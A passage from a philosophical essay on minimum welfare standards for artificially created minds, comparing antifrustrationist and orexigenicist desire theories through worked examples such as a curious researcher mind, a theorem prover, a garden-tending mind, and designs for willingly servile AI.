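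A maker's purpose can also matter. Nagel thought we have a special reason not to aim at harming someone, as an end or as a means, which doesn't apply in the same way to harm we merely foresee. One engineer might make a tutor fond of its students because fond tutors teach better, knowing that some students will leave. Another might make a tutor that always misses somebody, because lonely tutors work harder. Both tutors could have an unmet desire of strength 30, but what the second engineer does seems clearly worse. None of the five rules distinguishes between the two cases, because they measure only the state of the mind, so a floor would need a further rule against using frustration as a tool.

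### Preventing suffering and making new lives

People who prioritize preventing suffering have little reason to object to a strict welfare minimum. Vinding once held that failing to create a large, happy population was in some ways as bad as genocide. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, and that not creating someone causes that person neither. On this view, if a minimum is so strict that nobody builds any minds, the minds that could have been built miss nothing that matters.

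They would still disagree about which rule to adopt. Somebody who cares only about felt suffering would accept the stargazer, while an antifrustrationist would count its unmet wish as a small harm. Both would reject the balance rule, because it lets the tutor's pleasant mornings make up for its miserable evenings. A defender of consent-based views would first want to know whether the tutor ever wishes it didn't exist. The essay on Reducing Suffering suggests that a few brief moments of wishing this don't condemn an otherwise nice life, but that moments of unbearable pain might. It also raises a hard case for this approach, a world of creatures in unending agony who would still rather have existed. It suggests that part of each creature's brain is probably objecting, but also that some part of every brain is presumably upset at any given time.

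People who want many new lives because they think good lives make the world better will find the zero rule intolerable. In the example above, a thousand minds have 200 desires each. On the orexigenicist measure, each mind has an expected welfare of 200 − 4, or 196, so forbidding them all would give up 196,000 units of expected welfare to avoid 2,000 units of frustration. An antifrustrationist would agree on how many desires come true but would count only the 2,000 units of frustration.

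The balance rule, applied to expected rather than actual welfare, best suits people who think that adding good lives makes the world better. Strict total utilitarians among them would still reject it as an absolute guarantee to each mind, because a life with a negative balance may be worth creating if it does enough good for others. They could support a minimum only as a useful policy, for example because makers tend to be too optimistic about their own designs.

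Both groups could probably agree to a ban on strong, felt frustration that the mind would not accept for the sake of the rest of its life. The ban would exclude the worst outcomes and still permit most of the minds that the friends of new lives want to build. The two groups would still disagree about whether to build those minds. The encyclopedia entry *Antifrustrationism* quotes Fehige's view that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". A welfare minimum is compatible with both this view and its denial, since a maker who builds nothing always complies.

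## Minds whose wants never end or cannot be met

A welfare minimum is hard to apply to a mind that will always want something else. The stargazer and the tutor each had a fixed set of desires, so an inspector could list them and check which were frustrated. A mind built for research might form a new question every time it answered one, for as long as it ran. Its curiosity is open-ended, meaning that no finite achievement ends it. Open-ended desires are easy to confuse with unsatisfiable ones, which are desires for something that cannot happen. But a mind can keep wanting new things forever without any of its desires being frustrated.

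| Kind of want | Example | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring | To drink when thirsty | Avoidable with a reliable supply |
| Self-renewing | To answer the next question | Avoidable while the mind runs, likely when it stops |
| As much as possible | To prove as many theorems as possible | Depends on what would count as fulfilment |
| About the whole world | That nobody anywhere goes hungry | Almost certain |
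| In conflict with another mind's | To be the world's best chess player | Certain for somebody |
| Impossible | To find the largest prime number | Certain |

Thirst returns after every drink, but a maker who can guarantee a supply of water can satisfy it each time. Curiosity is different because answering one question raises the next.

A maker can do very little to satisfy wants about the whole world. If a mind wants nobody to go hungry, a single missed meal anywhere may frustrate it. The zero rule would therefore forbid building such a mind until hunger had ended. Barrett could avoid this result if only desires held for the mind's own sake counted, since the mind presumably wants people to eat for their sake. Without some such restriction, a million copies of the mind, each with this desire at strength 10, would add 10 million units of frustration to the world even if hunger did not increase.

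Conflicts between minds put a lower limit on total frustration. If two minds want to be the world's best chess player, with desires of strength 10 and 6, at least 6 units of frustration are unavoidable. If a hundred minds want it with strength 5, at least 495 are. Any of them might have got its wish if the others had not existed, so one engineer can push another engineer's mind below a minimum welfare level by building a better player. A single mind can also have conflicting desires, such as for both solitude and constant company.

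Some wishes for logical impossibilities may not count as desires under the feeling-based definition, which appeals to a clear view of what is wanted. For example, it isn't obvious that anyone can have a clear view of a largest prime, because a mind that saw the matter clearly would see that, as Euclid proved, there isn't one. The same argument doesn't rule out desires for physical impossibilities, since a mind can picture very clearly what it would be like to talk to someone who died a century ago.

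### Eagles on Wednesday

Fehige and Wessels point out that a desire and its object can have different dates. Suppose on Monday you want to see eagles on Wednesday. If you do see them, your desire was already fulfilled on Monday, even though you couldn't have known it then. You weren't frustrated on Tuesday either, because you never wanted to see eagles on Tuesday.

If you had wanted on Monday to see eagles right then, seeing them on Wednesday would not have fulfilled that desire. Thirst is usually like this, since a thirsty person wants water now, not sometime this week.

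An endless stream of wants therefore need not contain any frustration. Each want can come true at the time it is for, while newer ones keep arising. There are two main ways for frustration to get in. The wants may be for now, in which case every delay counts, or the mind may stop running while some of its wants are outstanding. (Someone could still fulfil a few of those afterwards, such as a wish to have a listener someday, but nobody can give a mind an answer after switching it off.)

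Suppose a curious mind gains four desires a year, each of strength 1, and fulfils each one after six months. About two are pending at any time (4 per year × 0.5 years). Over ten years it gains forty desires, and its maker keeps it running until it has fulfilled the last. It stops wanting each thing once it has it, as people stop wanting to know an answer once they find it out. The table gives its lifetime welfare, calculated as before by multiplying strength by time.

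| | Waiting doesn't count | Waiting counts |
|---|---|---|
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | −20 |
| Orexigenicism | +20 | −20 |

If waiting doesn't count as frustration, all forty desires were fulfilled throughout the six months that the mind had them. If it does count, they were frustrated throughout those months, and even the orexigenicist's total is −20, because each desire disappears the moment it is fulfilled, leaving no period of fulfilment to offset the wait. If the mind went on wanting each thing for another six months after getting it, as someone may go on wanting a house she has bought, the orexigenicist's total would rise to 0, while the antifrustrationist's would stay at −20.

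These figures assume that how long someone holds a desire matters. Heathwood notes that desire theorists agree less about this than about the importance of strength. Someone who ignored duration would give each fulfilled desire the same weight whether it took six months or sixty years to fulfill.

Suppose instead that the maker switches the mind off early, with two desires outstanding. If the mind has held them for a combined half a year, it ends with a frustration of 0.5, even if waiting doesn't count. That is a small amount, but it grows quickly with ambition, so makers of ambitious minds have more reason to worry about how those minds end. If each desire took fifty years to fulfil, a mind that had run for at least fifty years would have about 200 pending at any time. Switching it off would frustrate all 200, which it would have held for about twenty-five years on average, giving a total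 frustration of around 5,000.

If waiting for a desire to be met counts as frustration, anyone setting a welfare floor also has to choose the period it covers. This mind accumulates 2 units of frustration a year, so under a lifetime cap of 20 its maker would have to switch it off after about ten years, even if it was enjoying itself and had plenty of questions left. A cap of 2 units a year would let it run indefinitely.

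As with the novelist's book, whether waiting counts depends on exactly what the mind wants, which its maker might not be able to tell by watching it. A mind that wants to know an answer someday may do the same work in the same order as one that can't bear not knowing it yet.

### As much as possible

Suppose a mind has a desire of strength 40 to prove as many theorems as possible, and it proves 900 before its maker switches it off. How frustrated was the mind?

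On an all-or-nothing reading, the desire is fulfilled only if the mind proved as many theorems as it could have. If "could have" means with the hardware and time it was given, a diligent mind might succeed, but wasting a single afternoon would leave it at −40. If it means with any amount of hardware and time, the mind could always have proved more, so the desire cannot be satisfied.

Another approach is to measure progress towards a fixed target. If the target is 1,000 theorems, the mind has nine tenths of what it wanted and its frustration is 4, but if the target is a million, its frustration is 39.96.

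David Benatar, a philosopher who argues that it is wrong to have children, measures human knowledge against omniscience in *No life is good*, an essay for Philosophy Press. He concludes that even the most knowledgeable people are close to the bottom of the scale. He rejects the reply that we should judge human lives by human standards. He imagines a species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose members suffer more than most of us do. We couldn't defend their lives by saying that anyone much better off would belong to a different species. Similarly, a maker can't excuse a mind's misery by saying that no mind of that model could have fared better.

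But measuring from omniscience still needs a justification. Landau (2021), in *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives*, observes that we could just as well measure how far we are from knowing nothing. He adds that the first units of many goods matter much more than later ones, so for those goods, distance from the top of the scale is a poor guide to how well someone is doing.

A desire theorist can also object that lacking omniscience doesn't frustrate people who don't want it. Landau reports Benatar's answer that people limit their goals to what they think they can get, and that their lives would look much worse to them if they didn't. An antifrustrationist could accept this but conclude that people are better off not wanting omniscience, because wanting it would give them one more frustrated desire.

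A third way to score the theorem prover is to assume that each new theorem reduces its frustration by less than the one before. Suppose its frustration after *n* theorems is 40 ÷ (1 + *n*/100). It starts at 40, falls to 4 after 900 theorems, and keeps falling without reaching zero. The mind can never meet the zero rule, but it meets a cap of 20 after 100 theorems.

Finally, the desire might be graded with no natural zero. The mind prefers 901 theorems to 900 and 902 to 901, and its desire consists only of such preferences. We could score *n* theorems as *n*, *n* − 500 or *n* − 5,000, and each scale would predict the same choices, including choices between gambles. But we can't tell whether the mind meets a welfare floor without knowing which scale is right, because 900 theorems could score +900, +400 or −4,100.

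Mathison takes from Sumner two tests for a complete theory of welfare. The theory must specify how well off someone is at any time, as well as whether her welfare is rising or falling, and it must include a neutral level between good and bad. He compares the first test to a measure of wealth, which should give the sum a person has as well as her gains and losses. A purely graded desire gives only the gains and losses in welfare.

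| What fulfilment would be | Welfare from this desire after 900 theorems | Cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the most it could have (it could have proved more) | −40 | Fails |
| A target of 1,000 | −4 | Passes |
| A target of a million | −39.96 | Fails |
| Diminishing returns | −4 | Passes |
| Graded with no zero | No figure | No verdict |

The number of theorems is the same in every row, so whether the mind is above or below the floor depends only on how we describe what it wanted. Its feelings might help us choose a description. If it would be content on reaching a thousand, it has a target. If it would long for more at any number, the first row looks right. It might also welcome each new theorem without minding the lack of the next, like Susan with her Nobel Prize, in which case it is doubtful that it is badly off at any number. An engineer whose specification says only "maximise theorems"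 hasn't settled which of these minds she is making.

### When the list of desires is infinite

A mind might have a separate desire for each whole number to be written down by somebody. If each desire has strength 1, the mind's total frustration is infinite, and it is still infinite after someone writes down the first thousand numbers. That person seems to have done the mind some good, but subtracting one infinite total from the other gives no definite answer, so we can't use the totals to measure how much.

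Orexigenicism has an additional problem, because its totals mix positive and negative numbers. Suppose a mind has desires of strength 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on without end. The first, third, fifth and every other odd-numbered desire is fulfilled, and the rest are frustrated. Adding them up in that order gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … ≈ 0.69.

If we instead take two fulfilled desires for every frustrated one, we use exactly the same desires and get

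1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + … ≈ 1.04.

Counting the desires in a different order can give a different total, including a negative one. A mind's desires have no natural order, so the mind has no definite welfare, and there is no fact about whether it meets a floor of zero.

This can't happen under antifrustrationism, because fulfilled desires all score zero and unfulfilled ones all score below zero. The total is therefore the same in every order, but here it is minus infinity. That puts the mind below any finite floor, but a maker can't use the total to measure improvements. She could instead compare outcomes one desire at a time, as Fehige's Pareto principle compares them one person at a time. An outcome would then be better if it fulfilled more desires and newly frustrated none, which gives the visitor some credit.

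Infinitely many unfulfilled desires don't have to add up to infinite frustration. If their strengths were 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total would be only 2. It is also doubtful that a finite mind has infinitely many desires. Such a mind could never form a clear view of a number too long to read in its lifetime, so on the feeling-based definition it may not want anyone to write that number down. One could also describe the mind as having a single desire, for all the numbers to be written down, with a frustration of 1. These descriptions seem to fit the same mind, yet its frustration ranges from 1 to infinity depending on which one is used.

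### The Hydra

O'Donnell (2022), in *Pessimism, Political Critique, and the Contingently Bad Life*, describes one of the pessimist's arguments against desire theories of welfare. Even when we get what we want, the satisfaction is brief and tends to produce more desires, so one may wonder why anybody should bother to fulfil them. A guaranteed minimum would look rather futile if makers could never finish fulfilling their minds' desires.

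Fehige and Wessels discuss this insatiability objection and illustrate it with the Hydra, the monster of Greek myth that grew two heads for each one Heracles cut off. One reply is that many desires don't multiply when they are fulfilled. Someone who wanted to reconcile with her brother, and did, doesn't usually gain two new desires as a result. Landau quotes the philosopher Jason Marsh, who points out that billions of people want to see their families, talk to friends and listen to music, and do so.

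The objection also depends on the mistaken assumption that a task that never ends achieves nothing. Breakfast does a child good even though she will be hungry again by noon, and her later hunger is no reason to withhold it. The same is true of desires that come one after another. In the eagle case, wanting to see owls on Thursday doesn't mean that Wednesday's desire went unfulfilled.

Fulfilling some desires may nevertheless create new ones, and then the new ones should be counted too. Suppose that fulfilling a desire of strength 3 would create two desires of strength 2, both of which will be frustrated. Under antifrustrationism, fulfilling the first desire removes 3 units of frustration and adds 4, so it is better to leave it unfulfilled. Under orexigenicism, fulfilling it takes the mind from −3 to +3, a gain of 6, and the new frustration subtracts 4, so it is still worth doing. On either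 view, the new desires are a drawback to weigh when deciding which desires to fulfil, so they give no reason to stop caring about fulfilment.

This reply works better for existing people than for minds not yet created. Parents can't redesign a child whose wants multiply, but an engineer who foresees that a mind's frustrations will grow faster than anyone can deal with them has a strong reason not to build it that way.

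### Schopenhauer's pendulum

The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought that endless wanting makes life bad on balance, even for people who get much of what they want. Hassan reconstructs his argument in *Striving as Suffering*. Human beings are always striving for something. Striving comes from a lack, which is painful until we remedy it. When we succeed, the pleasure soon fades, and we either start striving again or become bored, which is also painful. Life therefore "swings back and forth like a pendulum between pain and boredom".

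Schopenhauer also held that satisfaction is only relief from wanting, and he compared human existence to a debt on which we spend our lives paying the interest. This comparison closely resembles Singer's ledger. But on Hassan's reading, Schopenhauer's argument is about pain, whereas an antifrustrationist also counts frustration that nobody feels.

The standard objection, which Eugen Dühring made as early as 1865, is that people enjoy striving. A marathon runner could reach the finish line sooner by taxi, but that would ruin the day. Schopenhauer seems to have known this, writing in a passage Hassan quotes that people need to struggle against resistance as moles need to dig.

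Hassan considers a weaker principle, that striving is painful only if it goes on too long. His example is Nick, who works extra shifts to buy a Ferrari. Nick enjoys looking forward to it at first, but he may become miserable if he has to keep this up for long enough. This principle is much more believable, but it no longer shows that everyone who strives suffers. Another weaker principle is that all striving involves at least a slight discomfort. Hassan thinks this makes Schopenhauer's debt look fairly easy to pay off. He reports David Woods's reply that people have a great many desires at once, some of which conflict, so slight pains could add up to a lot. Hassan concludes that the argument can't succeed without evidence about how often striving hurts, but that with such evidence it deserves to be taken seriously.

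That conclusion matters for created minds, because Schopenhauer's evidence came from humans and other animals. His model cases were hunger, thirst and sex, in which bodily needs cause discomfort. A mind without a body might work on a problem for years without feeling anything like an ache, or it might find every unanswered question agonising, and its maker would have to find out which. An endless supply of wants could even protect it from boredom, the other end of Schopenhauer's pendulum. Bored people typically want something to do, so boredom is itself a frustrated desire, and a mind that never runs out of questions would not have that desire.

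Janaway (2025) notes in *Schopenhauer and anti-natalism* that Benatar cites Schopenhauer on constant striving. Benatar concludes that people have a moral duty not to have children, but Schopenhauer accepted no such general duty. He thought suffering could even be useful, because it may lead a person to give up willing altogether. He regarded that state as the highest good, and only someone who exists can reach it.

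In his essay, Benatar gives three reasons for thinking that human desires are unfulfilled more than they are fulfilled. Many are never fulfilled, most of the others take time and effort to fulfil, and new desires soon replace those we do fulfil. Only the first reason is clearly about frustration. The second depends on counting waiting as frustration, which is right for thirst but not for wanting to see eagles on Wednesday. The third shows that wanting continues, but the curious mind's forty desires show that this is compatible with a score of zero.

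Landau objects that Benatar ignores that some desires matter more than others. Thomas Edison is said to have failed more than nine thousand times before he developed an effective battery. If each trial involved a hope that it would work, he had about nine thousand frustrated desires and one fulfilled desire, but it would be perverse to conclude that the project made his life worse. Landau says the important desire was the one Edison fulfilled.

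An orexigenicist can agree if the successful desire was strong enough to outweigh all the failures. An antifrustrationist can't say this. If each failed hope had a frustration of 0.01, nine thousand of them would leave Edison's welfare at −90 however much he wanted the battery. But she can reply that Edison presumably wanted each trial to succeed only as a means to getting a battery, and that desires for mere means don't count. His welfare would then be zero, unless he also cared about individual trials for their own sake.

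### Wanting to strive

People who enjoy a long effort sometimes say that the effort was the point. This could mean that striving is good in itself, whether or not anyone wants it. If so, it is one of the objective goods that antifrustrationism leaves out, and a maker who believes in such goods may weigh it against some frustration. But she could use it to excuse too much frustration, because for many goals people would gladly have the result without the effort. Hassan quotes Benatar, who asks who, wanting a cure for cancer, wants to go through the fight against it.

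It could also mean that the person wants to be striving. This is easier for an antifrustrationist to accept, because somebody who wants to be running gets what she wants for as long as she runs. The philosopher Kieran Setiya recommends a version of this idea in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*. Projects have an end, but activities such as walking, thinking about philosophy or spending time with friends have no point at which they are complete. A mind that mainly wanted to be doing such things could go on forever without those desires being unmet, as long as nobody interrupted it.

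O'Donnell takes an extreme case from Susan Wolf. In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a boulder up a hill forever, and it always rolls back down. Wolf imagines that he loves nothing more than rolling boulders. If he wants to be rolling them, his desire is endless but never frustrated, and he would pass even the zero rule. But if he wants the boulder to stay at the top, his desire is always frustrated. O'Donnell thinks the happy Sisyphus is still badly off in one way, because he falsely believes that his activity is meaningful. A desire theorist can partly accommodate this if Sisyphus also wants to do something meaningful, because that desire is frustrated.

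A mind can want both the effort and the result, and these wants may conflict. Suppose it wants to be working on an unsolved problem, with strength 15, and wants the solution now, with strength 10. It can't have both, so it must have at least 10 units of frustration. If it wants the solution only someday, the two wants need not conflict, since it can work for years and then get the answer.

Such timing doesn't help if the problem has no solution. Suppose an engineer needs a mind that will search enthusiastically through large numbers, so she gives it a wish to find the largest prime, with strength 10, and a love of searching for it, with strength 15. Assume that both count as desires. Under orexigenicism the mind is at +5, so its pleasure in the search might seem to justify the arrangement. Under antifrustrationism it is at −10. The engineer could show it Euclid's proof that there is no largest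 prime. If it wanted to search only on condition that there was something to find, both desires might lapse and its score would rise to 0. If it loved the search unconditionally and now had to give it up, its score would fall to −15, which is worse than if she had let it keep searching.

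## Giving created minds desires that are easy to satisfy

The engineer who made the mind that searched for the largest prime could have prevented 10 units of its frustration by making it love searching without wanting to find anything. Makers who have to keep frustration low will look for similar ways to reduce it in every design, and mostly they will do so by making minds that want less.

Suppose a maker is designing a mind to run a public garden. Her first draft has four desires, each of strength 10.

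| Desire | Chance of fulfilment | Expected frustration |
|---|---|---|
| That the plants get enough water | 99% | 0.1 |
| That visitors enjoy the garden | 90% | 1 |
| That a rare orchid flowers | 50% | 5 |
| That the garden wins a national prize | 10% | 9 |

The total is 15.1, so a floor that capped expected frustration at 10 would require her to revise the design. The next table shows some changes she could make to the first draft, ignoring how long the mind holds each desire.

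| Design | Expected frustration | Expected orexigenicist balance |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 15.1 | +9.8 |
| Leave out the orchid and the prize | 1.1 | +17.8 |
| Halve the strength of every desire | 7.55 | +4.9 |
| Want the prize only if it is within reach | 8.1 | +16.8 |
| Want as high a place in the competition as possible | 8.1 | +23.8 |
| Four wishes for things that will happen anyway | 0 | +40 |
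| No desires | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the desire for the prize is a good idea on either theory, since the gardener will probably not win it. The orchid has an even chance of flowering, so an orexigenicist doesn't mind whether the gardener hopes for it to flower, but an antifrustrationist would prefer a gardener without that hope. The remaining 1.1 comes from ordinary bad luck with water and visitors.

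Weakening a desire does not in itself change how likely it is to be frustrated, but it makes the frustration count for less. This can backfire if the gardener also tries less hard. If the strength of its wish for the orchid to flower drops from 10 to 8, and its reduced effort cuts the chance of a flower from 50 to 30 per cent, expected frustration rises from 5 (50 per cent of 10) to 5.6 (70 per cent of 8).

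A conditional wish lapses when its condition fails. In the table, the prize is within reach 30 per cent of the time, and the gardener then wins one time in three. The gardener therefore has a 20 per cent chance of missing an achievable prize, which accounts for 2 units of frustration instead of 9. This calculation is right only if the gardener doesn't care whether the prize is within reach. Someone who wants a cure if there is one is usually also sorry when there isn't, and that regret involves a further, unconditional desire.

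Suppose the gardener has the graded wish, 21 gardens compete, and each place below first adds 0.5 to its frustration. If it comes fifth on average, its expected frustration from the competition is 2. It still has some frustration whenever it doesn't come first, so grading the goal helps it meet a cap but not the zero rule.

Desires for what will happen anyway are safest if they concern dull, permanent facts. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, imagines making someone strongly desire that the number of fish in the Amazon be even, if it is. A maker who didn't know the number would have a 50% chance of installing a frustrated desire, and even if the desire was satisfied at first, the birth of another fish could frustrate it. It would be safer to make the gardener want winter to follow autumn.

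Such a gardener gets the best score in the table on both theories, although antifrustrationism gives the same score to a gardener that wants nothing. Neither gardener would have any reason to water the plants. A maker who needs a garden looked after will stop before making the gardener's desires that easy to satisfy, but the minimum welfare requirement gives her no reason to stop.

### The desires that are easiest to satisfy

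Richard Arneson raised this problem for desire theories of human welfare. If a good life is just one in which you get what you want, it seems you should form whichever desires are easiest to satisfy. He imagined being married and devoted to his family, philosophy and mountain biking, and then being offered a pill that would leave him wanting only things like mindless work and television.

This is repellent partly because the new desires are so impoverished and partly because Sam is abandoned. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a post discussing the example, separates the two by changing the pill so that Arneson would happily read science all day. That is a respectable way to live, but he would still be giving up everyone he loves, and the post argues that the pill would be worse for him if he preferred not to take it.

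A new mind has no counterpart to Sam, so only the complaint about poor desires applies to it. That complaint isn't about frustration, because the television watcher has very little. Anyone who thinks a maker should give a mind friendship or philosophy to care about, when television would satisfy it just as well, seems to be relying on a list of objective goods.

Rosati complains that the hypnotist alters the woman to suit the book. This complaint also changes when it is applied to creation, because nobody exists beforehand for the garden to suit or not suit, and it suits the gardener very well once the gardener exists. The maker may still have done wrong by starting with something easy to supply and then making somebody to like it. That is an objection to her reasons or to her power over the gardener, whose welfare could still be excellent.

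### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire theories, describes an operation that makes you want everything that actually happens. Afterward, you are pleased with the world and have no motivation to change it. Desire theorists can't object to the operation as they do to Nozick's experience machine, because people who have it really do get what they want.

Judging a change of desires by the desires a person had beforehand condemns nearly every change, including growing up, since people who stop wanting something usually stop pursuing it. Judging by the desires the person has afterwards avoids this problem, but it favours desires that are easier to satisfy. By that standard, taking up woodworking is better than starting to long to go to Mars, and wanting what is already the case is better still. A mind that doesn't exist yet has no earlier desires, so its maker can judge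 only by the later ones, which favours giving it desires that are easy to satisfy.

Another suggestion is that new desires should develop coherently from old ones. *The Desire Machine* objects that few adults' desires developed coherently from what they wanted at age five. It adds that somebody with no desires is perfectly coherent, though we think it would be better for him to gain some. The requirement would also show only that you shouldn't enter the machine, not that you would be worse off inside.

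The paper's own solution is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, just as fear is fitting when its object is dangerous. Satisfying a desire adds more to welfare the more fitting the desire is. The machine makes people want every injustice that occurs, and those desires are unfitting, so satisfying them adds little to their welfare.

An antifrustrationist can't solve this by giving less value to satisfied desires that are unfitting, because on her view every satisfied desire is worth zero. She could discount frustrated desires that are unfitting, but that would give makers a reason to install silly ones. If the wish for a red tree were a tenth as fitting as the wish for a listener, frustrating it would count as a tenth of the harm, so a maker who expected to disappoint a mind could reduce the counted harm by having it wish for red trees.

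The requirement that desires be fitting only loosely constrains makers. *The Desire Machine* allows fitting desires to differ between creatures, so it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for the dog's owner to want it. Because a maker decides what sort of creature she makes, she can build a mind to sort laundry and say that sorted laundry is fitting for it to want.

### Wants that shrink to fit a life

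People often lower their hopes to match what they can get, and philosophers call the resulting desires adaptive preferences. One could argue that these preferences don't count because of where they came from, and that desires installed by a maker don't count for the same reason.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, discusses a milder case of interference. A man stays up watching infomercials until he wants nothing more than a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Often he will no longer want it by the time it arrives. It then does him no good on Heathwood's version of the desire theory, which requires a desire to last while its object is present. He may also have spent money he needed for other things. But if he is glad to have the device and remains so, Heathwood thinks he is better off, and that we shouldn't deny this just because we dislike how he came to want it.

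It seems right that a created mind's desires shouldn't be dismissed because they were programmed. If the gardener longs for the orchid, the fact that somebody programmed the longing is a poor excuse for neglecting the orchid. But the same reasoning applies to desires that are easy to satisfy, so a programmed wish for winter to follow autumn would count too.

Suppose a woman can't read, has never had the chance to learn, and says she doesn't want to. On the simplest view, she has no unmet desire to read, so teaching her would benefit her only if it helped her get something else she wanted. Fehige and Wessels's definition of desire gives a better answer because it depends on how she would feel if she clearly imagined being able to read, which she may never have done. If the thought of reading her son's letters by herself would delight her, she has an unmet desire to read, despite what she says.

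This helps when hardship has hidden a desire, but not when a maker has removed the disposition to have it. She could build a mind that fully understood what reading was like and felt nothing at the thought of it, leaving no hidden desire for an inspector to find. Human adaptation is seldom so thorough, which may be why people suspect that the contented poor are frustrated underneath, but the same suspicion about a well-designed mind could be false.

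### When wanting nothing is a calamity

Hemmerich's Anna, who wants only to stay in bed, gets the best possible score under antifrustrationism. Tully (2017), in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, argues that some people with depression stop wanting anything. Psychologists distinguish a loss of wanting from a loss of liking. A depressed person who has lost only the wanting may still enjoy a meal she had no urge to eat. When she loses both, each joyless experience weakens her motive to try again, and Tully thinks this can continue until she has no desires left.

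His main evidence is Viktor Frankl's description of prisoners in Nazi concentration camps who lay on their bunks and responded to neither threats nor blows. They were plainly in a terrible state, yet a desire theory seems to imply that nothing about it was bad for them, that freeing them would not have helped them, and that beating them could not have made things worse.

Tully considers several replies. The prisoners might have wanted to want things, but an animal can probably fall into the same condition without that higher-order desire. A fully informed version of a prisoner might want him to be freed, but it is unclear why more information would make someone who cares about nothing start to care. A prisoner's past desires might still count, but then Tully, who once wanted to be an astronaut, would be harmed today by not being one.

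The most promising reply is that depression blocks desires without removing them, which would explain why so many return on recovery. In response, Tully doubts that a friend would do him any good by serving lasagne, his favourite dish, if depression had blocked his taste for it so that he neither wanted nor enjoyed it. This is persuasive, but the same reasoning is less persuasive about freedom, because many people will think that the prisoner's blocked desire to see his family is why his release matters.

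With a created mind, it may be easier to tell whether a desire is gone or only blocked from having any effect, because a maker with access to the mind's workings might be able to check. Tully draws a similar distinction between a vase that is no longer fragile because its microscopic structure has changed and one that is still fragile but hasn't broken. A maker who has only blocked a desire shouldn't get credit for removing the frustration.

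A mind made never to want anything differs from the prisoners. They had lost families, plans and the capacity to care about either, and cruelty had made them indifferent. A mind that is indifferent from the start has lost nothing, so many people would pity it much less, and some wouldn't pity it at all. But one of Tully's points still applies in full. If a minimum welfare standard measures only frustration, nothing done to a mind without desires can violate it. The mind's maker could lock it in a cupboard or smash it to pieces and still comply. That is a serious gap in the standard, even if one is unsure whether the mind's existence is bad for it.

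### Changing a mind that already exists

Designing a gardener to have modest wants is different from removing ambitious wants it already has. Zinke thinks that altering someone's preferences is sometimes right. Her example is a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but can't sing. Lessons won't help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sport.

Zinke also describes a preference adjustment machine, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and installs the strongest possible preferences for whatever is the case. She finds it counterintuitive that everyone should be plugged into it. To distinguish the machine from the case of the parents, she suggests satisfying people's existing preferences first and changing them only if satisfying them is impossible. She admits that preference utilitarians have no obvious justification for this priority. The best reasons for it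 seem to concern autonomy or being the author of one's own preferences, and a theory that values only satisfaction does not easily account for those.

A mind's wish to keep its desires gives them little protection, since a manipulator can remove that wish first. Zinke notes that a self-referential wish, such as the wish that nobody interfere with this very wish, may be an exception. A manipulator can't remove such a wish without going against it, though on a utilitarian view, enough satisfaction elsewhere may make up for this.

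Suppose the gardener from the first draft has been running for a year when its maker turns it into a car park attendant with an expected frustration of only 1. If a desire stops counting when she deletes it, she has reduced the mind's expected frustration from 15.1 to 1. If the old desires still count, and the garden dies without its gardener, all four of them fail and the total rises to 41, so the change has made things much worse.

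*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* sets two conditions for explaining why such manipulation is bad for the one who undergoes it. The frustration of the original attitudes must count, and the new attitudes must not be able to make up for it fully. Antifrustrationists meet the second condition because they hold that a new satisfied desire never makes up for anything. The first is harder for them to meet because it requires counting desires that the mind no longer has, and Tully's lost wish to be an astronaut shows why that is unattractive.

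Whether an old desire still counts might depend on how it disappeared. In reply to a comment on the post, its author notes that people who change their own preferences through practice usually want to do so. One could therefore keep counting an old desire only if its owner would have objected to losing it. Tully presumably didn't object to outgrowing the wish to be an astronaut, whereas the gardener would probably have objected to the car park. This rule would need some protection against a maker who removed the objection first. One option is to consider what the mind would have said before she changed anything.

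The attendant may not be the same mind as the gardener. The post suggests that identity is a matter of degree, depending on how many memories and dispositions a later self inherits from an earlier one, and that killing and replacing someone is like an extreme form of changing their attitudes. If nothing of the gardener survives, its maker has ended one mind and created another. The gardener then died with all four desires unfulfilled, so its frustration counts even on a theory that ignores deleted desires. A maker who wants a good score therefore has a reason to insist that the attendant is the same mind, however little the two have in common.

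### Minds built to want their work

The makers of an artificial mind would probably be most tempted to make it want to do whatever they need done. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen argued that it could be permissible to design robots that are as intelligent as people and want to serve human ends. Critics reply that it would then also be permissible to engineer human beings as eager servants. Petersen answers that few ethical views can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations they offer don't apply to robots.

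Petersen has a strong case if we consider only frustration. A mind that wants clean laundry, in a house with plenty of washing and a reliable machine, may get what it wants more often than most people do. Any frustration comes from its dependence on others. If it is devoted to one family and the family moves abroad without it, it could be worse off than a mind with interests of its own. The maker can prevent this by making it want to serve whoever owns it. That removes the frustration but makes the mind more servile, so a minimum welfare standard based on frustration would wrongly favor the more servile design here.

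In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to servility itself. They are especially concerned that people will be tempted to create minds with moral standing like ours that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. One example is a conscious probe that wants to fly into the Sun to collect data. The probe may get everything it wants, so a limit on unmet desires would not rule out creating it. They argue that a being that matters as much as a person ought to have a proper sense of its own worth, and they propose designing such minds with self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than the ones they started with.

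Adam Bales (2025) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A defender of designed servants can reply that nobody chooses their first desires, and that humans get theirs from evolution and upbringing. But evolution didn't give humans desires in order to benefit from their work, as a designer of servants would. Parents do sometimes raise a child to take over the family business, and people tend to think worse of them the more they close off the child's alternatives.

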